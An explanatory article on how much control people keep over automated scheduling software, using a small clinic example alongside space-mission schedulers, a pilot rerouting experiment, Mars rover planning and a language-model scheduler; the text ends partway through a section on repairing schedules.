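# Human control in automated scheduling: advice, override, backtracking and what users accept

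## What a scheduling system decides and where people can intervene

A schedule assigns activities to times and to the resources they need, such as people, rooms, machines and power, which only a limited number of activities can use at once. Hospitals schedule operations, shops schedule shifts, and space agencies schedule experiments. Software has helped with this work for decades. Some systems only check a timetable that a person draws up, while others produce the whole timetable and send it out before any staff member has read it. Most fall somewhere between, and it can be hard to tell how much the person using them decides.

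Scheduling software works from a description of what counts as an acceptable schedule. A hard constraint is a requirement that a valid schedule must satisfy. A soft constraint is a preference that the schedule may break, but with a penalty. *Sharing Intelligence*, by Geoffroy, Gohring and Britt, describes MAESTRO, a space-mission scheduler under development from 1986 at the aerospace company Martin Marietta. The paper gives the example of an experiment that must run in daylight (hard) and should preferably run around 10 a.m. (soft). The objective is the rule that ranks valid schedules, usually by adding up the penalties for the preferences they break. The solver is the part of the software that searches for a schedule.

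### A clinic with six patients

Take a small clinic. Two therapists, Ana and Ben, each have one-hour slots at 9, 10, 11 and 12. Patients P1 and P2 each need Ana at 9 or 10. P3 needs Ben at 9. P4 takes either therapist at 10 or 11, P5 takes either at any time, and P6 takes either at 12. Here is a schedule that works:

| | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | P1 | P2 | P5 | free |
| Ben | P3 | P4 | free | P6 |

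The planner (the person who makes, edits or approves the schedule) sits at the front desk. Ana and Ben are scheduled workers because the schedule sets their working time.

If we ignore everyone's needs, six patients can go into eight slots in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 ways. The hard constraints cut this to 36. P1 and P2 fill Ana's first two hours in either order (2 ways), P3 has one possible slot, P4 has three left, P6 has two, and P5 can take any of the three that remain.

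The best of the 36 valid schedules depends on what the clinic wants. Suppose it wants each therapist to see three patients and nobody to sit idle between patients. Twenty of the schedules split the patients evenly and eight avoid idle gaps, but none does both. Both therapists start at 9, and one of them has to see P6 at 12. That therapist either works four hours straight, which leaves the other with two patients, or has a gap. The schedule above splits the patients evenly and leaves Ben idle at 11. Somebody has to decide whether an idle hour is worse than an uneven split, because more computing won't settle it. That person may be a manager who set the priorities months ago.

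A computer can check 36 schedules, or 20,160, in an instant. With six therapists, four slots each and 20 patients, there are about 2.6 × 10²² arrangements, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 800,000 years. Exhaustive search is unnecessary here, though, because fast exact methods can match patients to slots as long as each patient needs just one. Scheduling becomes harder when activities vary in length, depend on each other and use several resources at once. Many such problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every instance without the running time growing extremely fast as instances get larger.

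Geoffroy and colleagues use the example of a space shuttle flight in December 1990. The shuttle carried four main astronomical instruments, three of which shared one pointing system. Each observation needed an instrument, power, cooling, computer time, communications, crew in orbit and on the ground, and a visible star at the same time, while other observations competed for the same resources. Geoffroy and colleagues call problems like this intractable for pure optimization.

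MAESTRO therefore built its schedules by rules of thumb. It picked an activity (or a set of activities with linked timing), put it somewhere that satisfied every hard constraint, subtracted the resources it used, and repeated until nothing more would fit. To choose the next activity, it calculated each one's "opportunity", meaning all the places it could still go, and weighed that alongside criteria such as priority. In the clinic, P3 starts with one possible place, P1, P2 and P6 with two each, P4 with four and P5 with eight. Placing those with the fewest places first works well, but placing P5 first, with Ana at 9, leaves either P1 or P2 without a place.

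A schedule built this way is valid, but it may not be the best one. Today's solvers can sometimes prove that a schedule is optimal, but only for the objective they were given. In either case, a person may be able to improve the schedule. Geoffroy and colleagues admit that their software "occasionally did stupid things" and that a small intervention by an experienced scheduler could help a great deal.

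### Dividing the work

With an advisory system, a person makes each decision while the software informs, checks or recommends. At the clinic, the planner drags P5 to Ana at 9, and the software warns that only one slot is left for P1 and P2. The planner then moves P5 to 11. The software might also recommend a slot for every patient, but the planner would still make each booking.

In a mixed-initiative system, a person and a solver both make and change parts of the same schedule. Suppose the planner knows that P6 gets on better with Ben, which isn't in the data. The planner pins P6 to Ben at 12, and the solver may not change a pinned assignment. That leaves 18 valid schedules. The solver then fills in P1, P2 and P3 and offers three places for P4. The planner picks Ben at 10, and the solver completes the first schedule by putting P5 with Ana at 11.

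MAESTRO worked like this for much harder cases. A user scheduling a crystal-growing experiment could ask when the growth step might start, and the display showed every window still possible. If the user chose 14:00, the software worked out the start and end times this fixed for the first six steps. The user could then choose the next time by hand or leave the rest to the software.

An autonomous scheduler produces a complete schedule and puts it into effect without prior approval. At the clinic, it reads the six requests overnight, computes the schedule in the table above, enters it in Ana's and Ben's calendars and texts the patients. The planner can still ring P4 in the morning and change the schedule, but P4 may already have booked time off work.

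A single scheduling program can allow different degrees of human control. MAESTRO's users could choose only the period and the list of activities and leave the rest to the program. They could also adjust the weights behind its choices, select and place each activity themselves, or stop it partway, change the settings and let it continue. Geoffroy and colleagues note that whoever wrote an activity's description, with its hard and soft constraints, had already influenced the schedule before the user began.

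People also use "going back" for several unrelated things. In an override, a person replaces or forbids a decision made by the software, as when the planner moves P4 to Ben at 11 although the solver chose 10. In search backtracking, the solver undoes an earlier choice after reaching a dead end. For example, it tries P5 with Ana at 9, finds no room for P2 and takes P5 out again, usually without anyone seeing it. In a rollback, a user restores an earlier saved version of the schedule, such as the one from before lunch.

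### In, on and out of the loop

Whether the software's decisions need a person's agreement is separate from who builds the schedule, and the usual terms for this come from control engineering. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds "human in the loop" in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence written for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a person in the circuit and those without. The debate over weapons made a three-way version familiar. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a robot with a human in the loop can use force only on a human command, one with a human on the loop acts under an operator who can override it, and one with a human out of the loop acts without any human input.

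The terms also apply to the clinic. If the software computes the schedule at six in the evening and sends nothing until the planner approves it, the planner is in the loop. If it sends the texts at seven unless the planner stops them, the planner is on the loop. If it sends them with nobody watching, people are out of the loop.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that having a person in the loop differs in kind, not just in degree, from having a person on the loop. They propose a good test, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. With a person in the loop, the system produces no decision until that person contributes, whereas with a person on the loop, it runs by itself unless the person stops or changes it. If the clinic's planner goes home sick at five, patients hear nothing under the first arrangement but get their texts as usual under the second.

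Baum and Laux also divide the switch by timing. The planner who has from six to seven to stop the texts can still change tonight's schedule, while the planner who reads the log on Friday can only change how next week's schedules come out. A manager can also act beforehand by barring the software from moving a patient on the day of the appointment, then revise the rule after seeing how it works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the term "over the loop" for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance.

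A gate may be the weaker form of control, even though it sounds stronger. A planner who approves the whole clinic schedule with one click has technically agreed to six bookings, perhaps without reading any of them. By Baum and Laux's definitions, this planner is in the loop even if the click is routine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies their distinction and concludes that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight.

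The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, raises the same worry about advice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a risk-scoring tool at Durham Constabulary in England, where officers kept the final decision on custody but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS says organisations should treat a system as if it operated autonomously when people rely this heavily on its recommendations. Human Rights Watch similarly counted a robotic weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was too limited to matter.

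"Out of the loop" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), an experiment on a simulated control task, uses it for the poor performance of operators whom automation has left uninvolved. A planner with full authority to stop the schedule can still be out of the loop in this sense if they have lost track of what is going on.

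### Ten levels and four stages

The loop terms describe three positions. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced a scale with ten positions. The scale's wording has varied since, and the table follows the plain version in *Automation* (FAA, 2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard. It applies the scale to the single decision of where to put P4 once P1 and P2 have taken Ana's first two hours.

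| Level | What the system does | For P4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The planner works it out alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Lists Ben at 10, Ben at 11, Ana at 11 |
| 3 | Narrows the selection to a few | Lists Ben at 10 and Ben at 11 |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Suggests Ben at 10 |
| 5 | Executes the action if the user approves | Books Ben at 10 after a click |
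| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then executes | Books Ben at 10 unless the planner objects within ten minutes |
| 7 | Executes, then informs the user | Books Ben at 10 and notifies the planner |
| 8 | Informs the user afterwards only on request | Books Ben at 10; the planner has to look it up |
| 9 | Informs the user afterwards only if the system decides it is necessary | Books Ben at 10; a built-in rule determines whether the planner hears |
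| 10 | Acts autonomously without human intervention | Books Ben at 10 with no planner involved |

Baum and Laux point out that their break between gate and switch falls between levels 5 and 6, which is just one more step on the scale. The steps also measure different things. The number of options shrinks from level 2 to level 4, whereas at levels 7 to 9 the software has already acted and the levels differ only in what the planner learns about the action.

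Mixed-initiative systems also span several levels. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers 36 papers on software in which people and artificial agents share the work of analysing data on screen. In 20 of them the agent offered a few options, which is level 3. Other systems acted once the user approved, or acted first and informed the user afterwards.

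Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage a little or a lot. At the clinic, acquiring means collecting the patients' requests and the therapists' hours. Analysing means working out which slots remain possible for whom. Choosing means settling on one schedule, and acting means writing the calendars and telling people.

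Two clinics could both advertise a human in the loop while giving that person very different control over the schedule. In the first, patients fill in a web form, the software works out every possible slot, the planner chooses, and the software texts the patients. In the second, the planner phones everyone for their availability and types it in, the software chooses the schedule, and the planner phones everyone again with the result. The second planner does more work than the first but mostly relays information.

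The early stages determine which options people can choose from later. At level 3 in the table, the planner picks freely between two slots with Ben but never learns that Ana was free at 11. The EDPS observes that the output a user sees often reflects a series of analytical steps and decisions the system has already made.

### Why one label is not enough

People still tend to give a whole system one label, even when they could describe it by stages and levels. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who wants the Department of Defense to drop the loop terms altogether, uses adaptive cruise control to show that the label depends on which process one considers. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, even though the driver is doing the same thing in both cases.

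Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, add that the loop metaphor blurs being informed with being in control. A friend who keeps you in the loop passes on news without expecting a response. Ben is in the loop in this sense when his phone notifies him of tomorrow's appointments, but he can't change them. *Humanwashing* also argues that deployed decision systems contain no real loop, because outcomes don't routinely flow back to where the information came from. That seems too strong for scheduling, where news of a cancellation or a power failure does come back and forces a repair, which is a change to the existing schedule that makes it valid again. The paper's practical advice is still sound. It recommends asking who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect.

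Those questions need asking for each type of decision. Baum and Laux describe a vehicle that waits for the driver's consent before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The clinic's software could easily combine different levels of control in the same way. New bookings might wait for the planner's approval. When a patient cancels, the solver might offer the slot to someone else after a ten-minute veto window, which gives the planner control only if someone is at the desk during that time. Reminder texts might go out automatically. The cost of an idle hour might come from a settings page that the planner has never opened, leaving the planner no say over idle hours.

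## Choosing between advice, shared planning and a complete automatic plan

A clinic can let software fill its empty slots and still leave refusals to a person. The right division of work for each kind of decision depends mainly on how much time is available, how much relevant knowledge the software lacks, how many such decisions come up, how serious a mistake would be, and whether anyone can undo it.

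### Three decisions at the clinic

Suppose the clinic has grown, and on a normal day it now gets 60 routine booking requests, has to reschedule five patients, and gets one request that it may have to refuse.

| | Routine slot | Moving a booked patient | Refusing a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Days | Minutes to days | Usually a day |
| What the software doesn't know | Very little | Lifts, jobs, why the patient chose that time | Which rules could bend |
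| Number per day | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of a mistake | A phone call | A wasted hour | Perhaps no treatment |
| Can the clinic undo it? | Easily, at first | Only by disturbing the patient again | Not if the patient has given up |
| Sensible arrangement | Software books, planner can change it | Solver lists valid moves, planner chooses | Software advises, planner decides |

Routine bookings suit automation mostly because there are so many of them. Approving 60 bookings at two minutes each would take the planner two hours. The average time saved by approving a booking is the chance that the software's choice is wrong, times the chance that the planner notices, times the time a mistake would take to sort out later. If 2% of bookings are wrong, the planner catches half of those, and each would take ten minutes to sort out, approval saves six seconds per booking. The clinic would do better to let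 the software book and to make later changes easy.

The same calculation gives a different result when the solver moves an appointment. Say Ben is ill, and the solver moves his 10 o'clock patient to a free hour with Ana at 12. The patient gets a lift from a neighbour who starts work at noon, but that isn't in the solver's data. Suppose one move in five fails like this, and each failure wastes an hour of a therapist's time. If a planner rings each patient first and catches four in five of these failures, each call takes about five minutes and saves nearly ten on average.

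When time is short, it may help to split the decision in two. If Ben reports sick at six in the morning and the desk opens at half past eight, the software can tell the 9 o'clock patient straight away not to set out, and the planner can arrange the new appointment later.

With at most one refusal a day, the planner has time to think about it. The harm from a wrong refusal is hard to measure in minutes, and the clinic may never hear about it, because a patient who goes without treatment doesn't appear in the next day's schedule. A solver's failure to find a place for someone shows at most that none exists under its hard constraints. The planner may know that Ana would stay an hour late, or that another patient would be happy to come on Thursday. So the software could accept patients by itself but should leave refusals to the planner.

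The criteria conflict when a schedule involves many decisions and the software lacks information about a lot of them. Space missions have had this problem for decades.

### Opening up an autonomous scheduler

The space-mission scheduler MAESTRO began as an autonomous program whose users could set the weights on its criteria but little else. Geoffroy and colleagues gave users more control partly because the program occasionally made stupid decisions. They had also noticed that experienced human schedulers could do a lot with its intermediate results if they were free to follow their own strategies.

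The most valuable of these results was the opportunity calculation, which listed the possible times for each step of an experiment. One experiment that MAESTRO had to schedule separated substances with an electric field. It had thirteen steps in a fixed order, and four runs were planned. One step, flushing a buffer solution, took 35 minutes and needed a crew member, a chamber, tools, power, cooling and ten litres of water. MAESTRO listed all the valid times for every such step and no invalid ones, which nobody could do by hand for a whole mission.

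The calculation treated activities separately unless their timing was linked. It could list 14:00 as possible for two experiments when there was power for only one, just as P1 and P2 in the small clinic could each go to Ana at 9. Once MAESTRO placed one experiment, it recalculated the possible times for the other.

Users who wanted to choose the next activity by hand got a menu of those that still fitted, with MAESTRO's own choice marked. They could accept that choice without thought, so they could follow the program for most activities and step in for the few they cared about. If a user deleted an activity, MAESTRO asked for confirmation, removed any others whose timing depended on it, and listed the removals.

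Geoffroy and colleagues illustrate the handover with a user called Jane, who has a finished 24-hour schedule for a space laboratory that flies tomorrow. A fault cuts the laboratory's power by 25% between 8 and 11 a.m. Jane can ignore the problem for now or have MAESTRO repair the schedule. Before the repair, she can check the criteria MAESTRO will use, such as whether an activity has already started, and change their weights. Or she can look up which activities draw power during those hours, delete one, see whether the overload remains, and leave the rest of the repair to MAESTRO.

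Geoffroy and colleagues say Jane should step in when she has information or ways of reasoning that the program lacks, and only if time isn't critical. Those are two of the five criteria. Geoffroy and colleagues also assume that Jane is a skilled scheduler, which wouldn't be true of every clinic receptionist. They accept that a fully automatic scheduler can be enough where the strategy is easy to specify and never changes, as with the clinic's routine slots.

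During a power fault, MAESTRO could make all the deletions itself, or Jane could make them with good information to work from. Oddly, it couldn't recommend a single deletion for her to accept or reject.

Geoffroy and colleagues say only that sharing the work "may" lead to better schedules. They claim more confidently that users will accept a joint schedule much more readily than an automatic one, even when the two are about equally good. They give no data for this claim, but it is plausible, and experiments on people's preference for control have since examined it.

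### MAPGEN and the button that people rarely pressed

More than a decade later, NASA put shared planning to daily use. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004, and each needed a new plan every Martian day. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the software they built to help staff write those plans.

Staff had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, agree on a plan and prepare commands for the rover. Scientists requested more observations than would fit, to avoid wasting time or energy. The Tactical Activity Planner then used MAPGEN to build a detailed schedule from these requests and the engineering tasks. The planner presented the schedule at an approval meeting, where scientists and mission specialists criticised it and, ideally, accepted it after minor changes.

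MAPGEN's solver did the tedious work of breaking each activity into smaller steps, adding supporting activities, and continuously enforcing the flight rules. If the human planner moved one activity, the solver shifted others to keep the plan valid. The planner decided what to work on next and judged whether the plan was good. The solver never prompted the planner for help, and it added observations only when the planner told it to.

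The planner could have the solver schedule activities in three ways. With "plan all", the solver built a complete plan from everything on the list. With "plan selected goals", the planner picked some of the observations and the solver fit them into the existing plan. With "place selected goals", the planner chose one activity and a rough time for it, and the solver put it as close to that time as the rules allowed.

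"Plan all" produced plans with close to the largest possible number of observations, but planners rarely used it. Bresina and colleagues give two reasons. The plans had no structure that a planner could easily explain at the approval meeting. They also did not reflect preferences that nobody had managed to write into the software, such as which cuts the scientists would mind least, which patterns of power use were comfortable, and how hard a plan would be to turn into commands.

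Planners preferred to add a few observations at a time, have the solver fit them in, then review and adjust the result before continuing. The final plan was often similar to what "plan all" would have produced, but by then the planner understood it. Working this way also meant they nearly always had a complete plan ready if time ran out.

This complicates the advice that Jane should leave things to the program when time is critical. The Mars planners were under severe time pressure and still chose the method with more steps. A complete plan that arrives in seconds doesn't save much time if someone then needs hours to understand it well enough to sign it, so the time available has to cover checking as well as scheduling. At the clinic, nobody has to defend a routine booking before a committee, so an automatic answer does save time.

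Bresina and colleagues report what they saw during testing and operations. They don't count how often planners used each function or compare MAPGEN's plans with plans made some other way. But their report that users avoided the automatic planning function is still some evidence, because they made the function themselves.

They also report shortcomings, chiefly in the explanations. Planners wanted to know why the solver couldn't fit an activity in at a certain time. MAPGEN could produce a minimal set of constraints that couldn't all hold at once, but during planning such a set could contain hundreds. Only the developers used these sets when building plans, and they used them for debugging. Bresina and colleagues later found ways to shorten the sets by a factor of about ten, which could still leave a hurried planner with dozens of constraints. The clinic would have the same problem with refusals,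 because "No valid slot" is useless to the planner without a brief explanation of the cause.

MAPGEN also had almost no soft constraints. Scientists could require three images of the atmosphere to be at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but they couldn't ask for them to be as far apart as possible. They could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but they couldn't ask for it to be near noon. Planners could imitate a preference by tightening and loosening the hard limits until the plan looked right, but this took too long.

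Some of the other requests were about control. MAPGEN always kept the plan valid, but planners sometimes wanted to break a rule temporarily while they rearranged the plan. They wanted to pin part of a plan so that the solver couldn't change it. The solver tried to change as little as possible, but it didn't guarantee that any particular part would stay the same. Planners also wanted answers to questions such as what would have to be cut if the rover drove further.

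### Judging a plan that someone else has made

MAPGEN's users could avoid complete automatic plans, but many people must use software that presents a finished plan for them to decide on. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested how this affects judgement by asking 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute simulated flights around bad weather.

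Each pilot was randomly assigned one of three designs, with ten pilots per design. In the sketching design, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in fuel, arrival time and altitudes. In the second design, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The third design had all of these tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem. Every pilot got the same four cases in the same order.

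The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, was set up so that the computer's automatic suggestion was poor. It went east, between two large thunderstorm cells that could have grown together. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so it did not account for the risk that the gap would close. A western route was better, and the computer would have found it if the pilot had changed the default settings to allow light turbulence and light rain.

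| Pilots out of ten | Sketching | Route on request | Automatic route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: worked out more than one route in detail | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Case 1: chose the computer's suggested route, or drew the same one | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one type of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Researchers usually call this problem automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. The first case seems to be an example. Most pilots who got a route from the computer looked at it on a map of the whole country, thought it looked fine and took it. When those who had to draw their own route were picking the next leg, they zoomed in, saw how close one option came to the storm, and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Six of the ten chose a path that stayed further away. All the routes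 were reasonable, so nobody made a serious mistake, but the two groups hadn't thought about the same things.

The third case is harder to explain that way. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic suggestion worked out alternatives in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several produced the western route, saw moderate turbulence on its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then took the suggestion already on the screen without asking what would happen if the storms moved. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues conclude that "overreliance" is too shallow a label. These pilots did check, but they judged the alternative on a single fault and didn't examine the suggestion as critically.

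Leaving the planning to people can also lead to poor routes. In the second case, the northern route had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots in this group never looked at the wind display. All ten pilots with an automatic suggestion went north. In the third case, one sketching pilot drew a route around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. Another chose the dangerous eastern route without any suggestion, by picking one leg at a time and never comparing whole routes.

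The fourth case involved an isolated storm, and the designs made little difference. Seven of the pilots with an automatic suggestion went north, as did five in each of the other groups. A suggestion may matter less when there are only a few sensible options. Some pilots preferred the southern route, which used about 2% more fuel but stayed clear of the storm as it drifted north-east, so no single objective could have picked the route that every pilot preferred.

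The differences in the first case are statistically significant, but Layton and colleagues report no test for the choice of the poor route. An exact test comparing one pilot in ten with four in ten gives a p-value of about 0.30, so a gap at least that large would turn up about 30% of the time even if the designs made no difference. The experiment gives good evidence that a ready-made plan changes what people look at, but only weak evidence about how often this leads them to a bad decision. All of this evidence comes from 30 pilots using a research prototype.

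Even so, it casts doubt on one number in the clinic's calculation, the chance that the planner notices a mistake. That chance depends partly on what the planner had to look at before approving the schedule, and a finished schedule that looks sensible doesn't draw attention to its weak point.

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should offer the best route of each type, one north of the storm and one south, so that the pilot has to compare them. They also suggest a warning when a route comes too close to a developing problem. Similarly, on a day when Ben is ill, the clinic's solver could offer one schedule that shares the patients evenly and another without idle gaps, and mark the patients whose new times are based on a guess. Layton and colleagues caution that people may settle on one of the options offered and miss a better one that the computer never found.

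### When approval would arrive too late

All of this assumes that someone can look at the plan before it takes effect. On Mars, people can check a day's plan in advance, but not every change to it. The planet is on average 225 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes each way. *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI* notes that this distance rules out real-time control.

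The staff who used MAPGEN dealt with the same delay by approving a whole day's plan in advance. For more than two years after the Perseverance rover landed in February 2021, its staff also fixed the times of its activities beforehand. A fixed plan has to allow for things going badly. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built and operates the rover, reports in slides (JPL, 2024) that activity durations and temperatures on Mars were hard to predict, so staff overestimated and added a margin, which left some of the rover's resources unused.

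On 5 October 2023 the mission handed this part of the work to On Board Planner, scheduling software that runs on the rover itself. The software adjusts the schedule on the spot to current conditions and to how long activities really take (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). It revises the schedule 16 times a day on average, according to *Trusted AI on Mars*, a conference talk about the software. If each revision had to wait for an answer from Earth, the waits would total at least 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, even if staff replied instantly and the radio link were always open.

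The software is still in use after three years. Chien and colleagues report that the rover's idle time has fallen significantly, and Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that science productivity has risen by more than 10%.

People on Earth still have a great deal of control. According to JPL (2022), staff write a plan file and send it to the rover. The file sets limits within which the onboard software works out when each activity can run and when the rover should sleep.

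The contrast with MAPGEN has a lot to do with what each system decides. MAPGEN's planners had to choose which observations to drop, and scientists could reasonably disagree about those choices, so the planners needed a plan they could explain. The software on Perseverance mostly responds to events such as an activity finishing early or a battery having more charge than expected, and the rover has newer information about these than people on Earth do.

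*Trusted AI on Mars* describes the rover as a one-of-a-kind asset worth billions of dollars, which would normally be a reason to require more human approval. The mission couldn't rely on checking each revision, so it checked the scheduler before handing over control. The talk describes analysis, prototypes and tests, followed by a gradual introduction with staff training. According to JPL, development started in 2016 and the last desired capabilities arrived in May 2024. A clinic that wants an autonomous scheduler because Perseverance has one should take that eight-year timeline into account.

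The argument from delay doesn't apply well to most workplaces either. Complete plans go out of date on Earth too. Microsoft describes factories where a central system produces a plan, someone exports it to a spreadsheet, and then machines break down or materials arrive late. But a factory planner can walk over and look at the machine. If approval takes too long in a factory or a clinic, the cause is usually staffing or software design, which the organisation can change.

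### Letting a language model propose placements

Many of the difficulties so far come from knowledge that people can state in a sentence but struggle to turn into constraints. Language models offer a new way to use such sentences. *Engineering an Agentic Scheduler* (Sze and Zhang, November 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft in which a language model reasons about where to put activities, while ordinary code keeps the schedule and checks it.

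Their example is a shared martial arts facility. Team Red needs two two-hour daytime sessions of Muay Thai sparring, at least two days apart. Other teams compete for the same mat, ring and instructors, and have already booked some of the time.

The user uploads a spreadsheet of the last training programme. The application turns this and the user's requirements into explicit constraints in a fixed format, and a person can add guidance at an optional review step before scheduling starts. The language model then chooses candidate dates, uses software tools to look up free slots, and proposes a placement. Program code checks session length, total hours, spacing and conflicts. The application stores the current state of the schedule, and the model never writes the whole timetable at once.

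Sze and Zhang use the language model for wishes such as keeping Friday relatively light, or keeping related activities in the same half of the week. MAPGEN's planners would probably have liked this. A conventional solver can also keep Friday light, but someone must first decide how many sessions count as light and how large the penalty for an extra one should be. With a language model, the user can skip that step, but the schedule then depends on the model's interpretation of "light", which the user may not find out until the schedule appears.

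The amount of human control depends on how people use the system. It is a mixed-initiative system because the calendar updates on screen during a run and a user can resume a paused run with new instructions. A user who skips the review and gives no further instructions gets something much closer to the finished plan that Layton's pilots were shown.

Dividing the work between model and code protects well against some mistakes. If the model proposes a session when the ring is taken, a conflict check can catch it every time, however convincing the model's reasoning was. But if a constraint is wrong, the code will enforce it just as reliably. For example, Sze and Zhang first describe a training programme with at least two days "between" sessions, and later ask for sessions at least two days "apart". Monday and Wednesday are two days apart but have only one day between them. If the application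 uses the wrong meaning, a team could train with too little rest and the schedule would still pass every check. Someone who reads the constraints at the review step could spot this in seconds, which is a good reason to require that step when the spacing protects people from injury.

If a language model tries several placements and none works, there may still be one that does. For a problem as simple as the clinic's, an exact solver can quickly determine whether a workable placement exists. The clinic should run the solver before the planner tells anyone that there is no room.

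## Building an override that the schedule can absorb

Patient P5 rings the small clinic and asks for Ben at 10 instead of Ana at 11. The planner can type in the change within seconds, but P4 already has Ben at 10. Depending on how the software handles overrides, it might refuse the change, move P4, rearrange the whole morning, or accept the change and lose it overnight.

### What each kind of override leaves open

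| Override | At the clinic | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin an assignment | P5 sees Ben at 10 | One exact placement | Whether the therapist or the hour matters, and for how long |
| Forbid an assignment | P5 doesn't see Ana at 11 | One placement is out | Where P5 should go |
| Swap two assignments | P1 and P2 change places | Two placements, for now | Whether either has to stay there |
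| Change a weight | An idle hour costs twice as much | The ranking of all schedules | Which case prompted the change |
| Reject the whole plan | "Not this one" | One schedule is out | What was wrong with it |
| Stop execution | Send no more texts | Nothing further goes out | What to do about the texts already sent |

Rejecting the plan rules out only one of the clinic's 36 valid schedules, so the solver could next propose the same schedule with P1 and P2 swapped.

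A pin is much clearer, but it can fix too much. *Design of Human-computer Interfaces in Scheduling Applications* (Prenzel and Ringwelski, 2012) describes software for scheduling water suppliers' vehicle fleets, where a pin fixes both the vehicle and the start time of a job. A planner may care about only one of these. If P5 wants Ben but doesn't mind when, the software can use Ben's free slot at 11 without moving P4. The clinic's software should let the planner pin the therapist, the hour, or both.

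The University of Yamanashi Hospital in Japan is trying out a nurse-scheduling system with several of these overrides in six of its 19 wards. Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues (2025), in *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital*, explain that a head nurse can set a shift by hand, fix it, or clear part of the schedule for the solver to fill again. The head nurse can also list several acceptable shifts for a nurse on a given day, which leaves the solver more choice than fixing one shift, or list several unacceptable ones.

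Changing a weight has much wider effects. A planner who doubles the penalty for an idle hour to fill Ben's gap today may get lopsided schedules next week. But control over the objective can save people from making many small corrections. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators choose what a scheduler for unmanned vehicles should aim for. Operators who could select several objectives at once understood the situation better and intervened less often, though their missions didn't go significantly better.

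### Checking a change before making it

The software should check whether a change is valid, ideally before the planner has finished making it. In Prenzel and Ringwelski's design, the possible positions change colour as soon as the planner starts to drag a job. If the planner picks up P5, the clinic's schedule would look like this:

| | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Grey | Grey | P5 now | Green |
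| Ben | Grey | Yellow | Green | Yellow |

P5 can go into a green slot at once. A yellow slot works if another patient moves (here, P4 at 10 or P6 at 12). A grey slot can't work unless someone's requirements change, because P3 must have Ben at 9, and P1 and P2 need Ana's first two hours. A red slot breaks the patient's own requirements. P5 has no red slots, but a planner who picked up P3 would see seven.

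To tell yellow from grey, the software has to work out where the displaced patient could go. P4 can't take Ana at 10 because P1 or P2 needs that slot, but could see either therapist at 11. In a fuller schedule, P4 might displace a third patient, who might displace a fourth.

Prenzel and Ringwelski tested their set of features with 35 people over 105 hours. Schedule quality correlated with both having the features and using them. The correlation with use is hard to interpret, because people who schedule well may also use more of the features.

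The Mars rover software MAPGEN went further and let a planner drag an activity only within its valid range, as Bresina and colleagues explain in a paper for Ferguson, Hayes and Sullivan's *Workshop on Mixed-Initiative Planning and Scheduling* (2005). If two activities couldn't overlap, the one being dragged pushed the other ahead of it, which kept them in an order that the solver had often chosen arbitrarily. MAPGEN therefore added a "super-move", which temporarily dropped the solver's ordering choices so that the planner could reverse them. The clinic's schedule should likewise grey out a slot only when a patient's requirements rule it out, never just because the solver happened to put P1 before P2.

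### Repairing the schedule or solving it again

Suppose the planner pins P5 to Ben at 10. A repair moves only P4, to 11, while a fresh solve ignores the old schedule and may produce a quite different one.

| | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, after repair | P1 | P2 | P4 | free |
| Ben, after repair | P3 | P5 | free | P6 |
| Ana, after a fresh solve | P2 | P1 | P4 | P6 |
| Ben, after a fresh solve | P3 | P5 | free | free |

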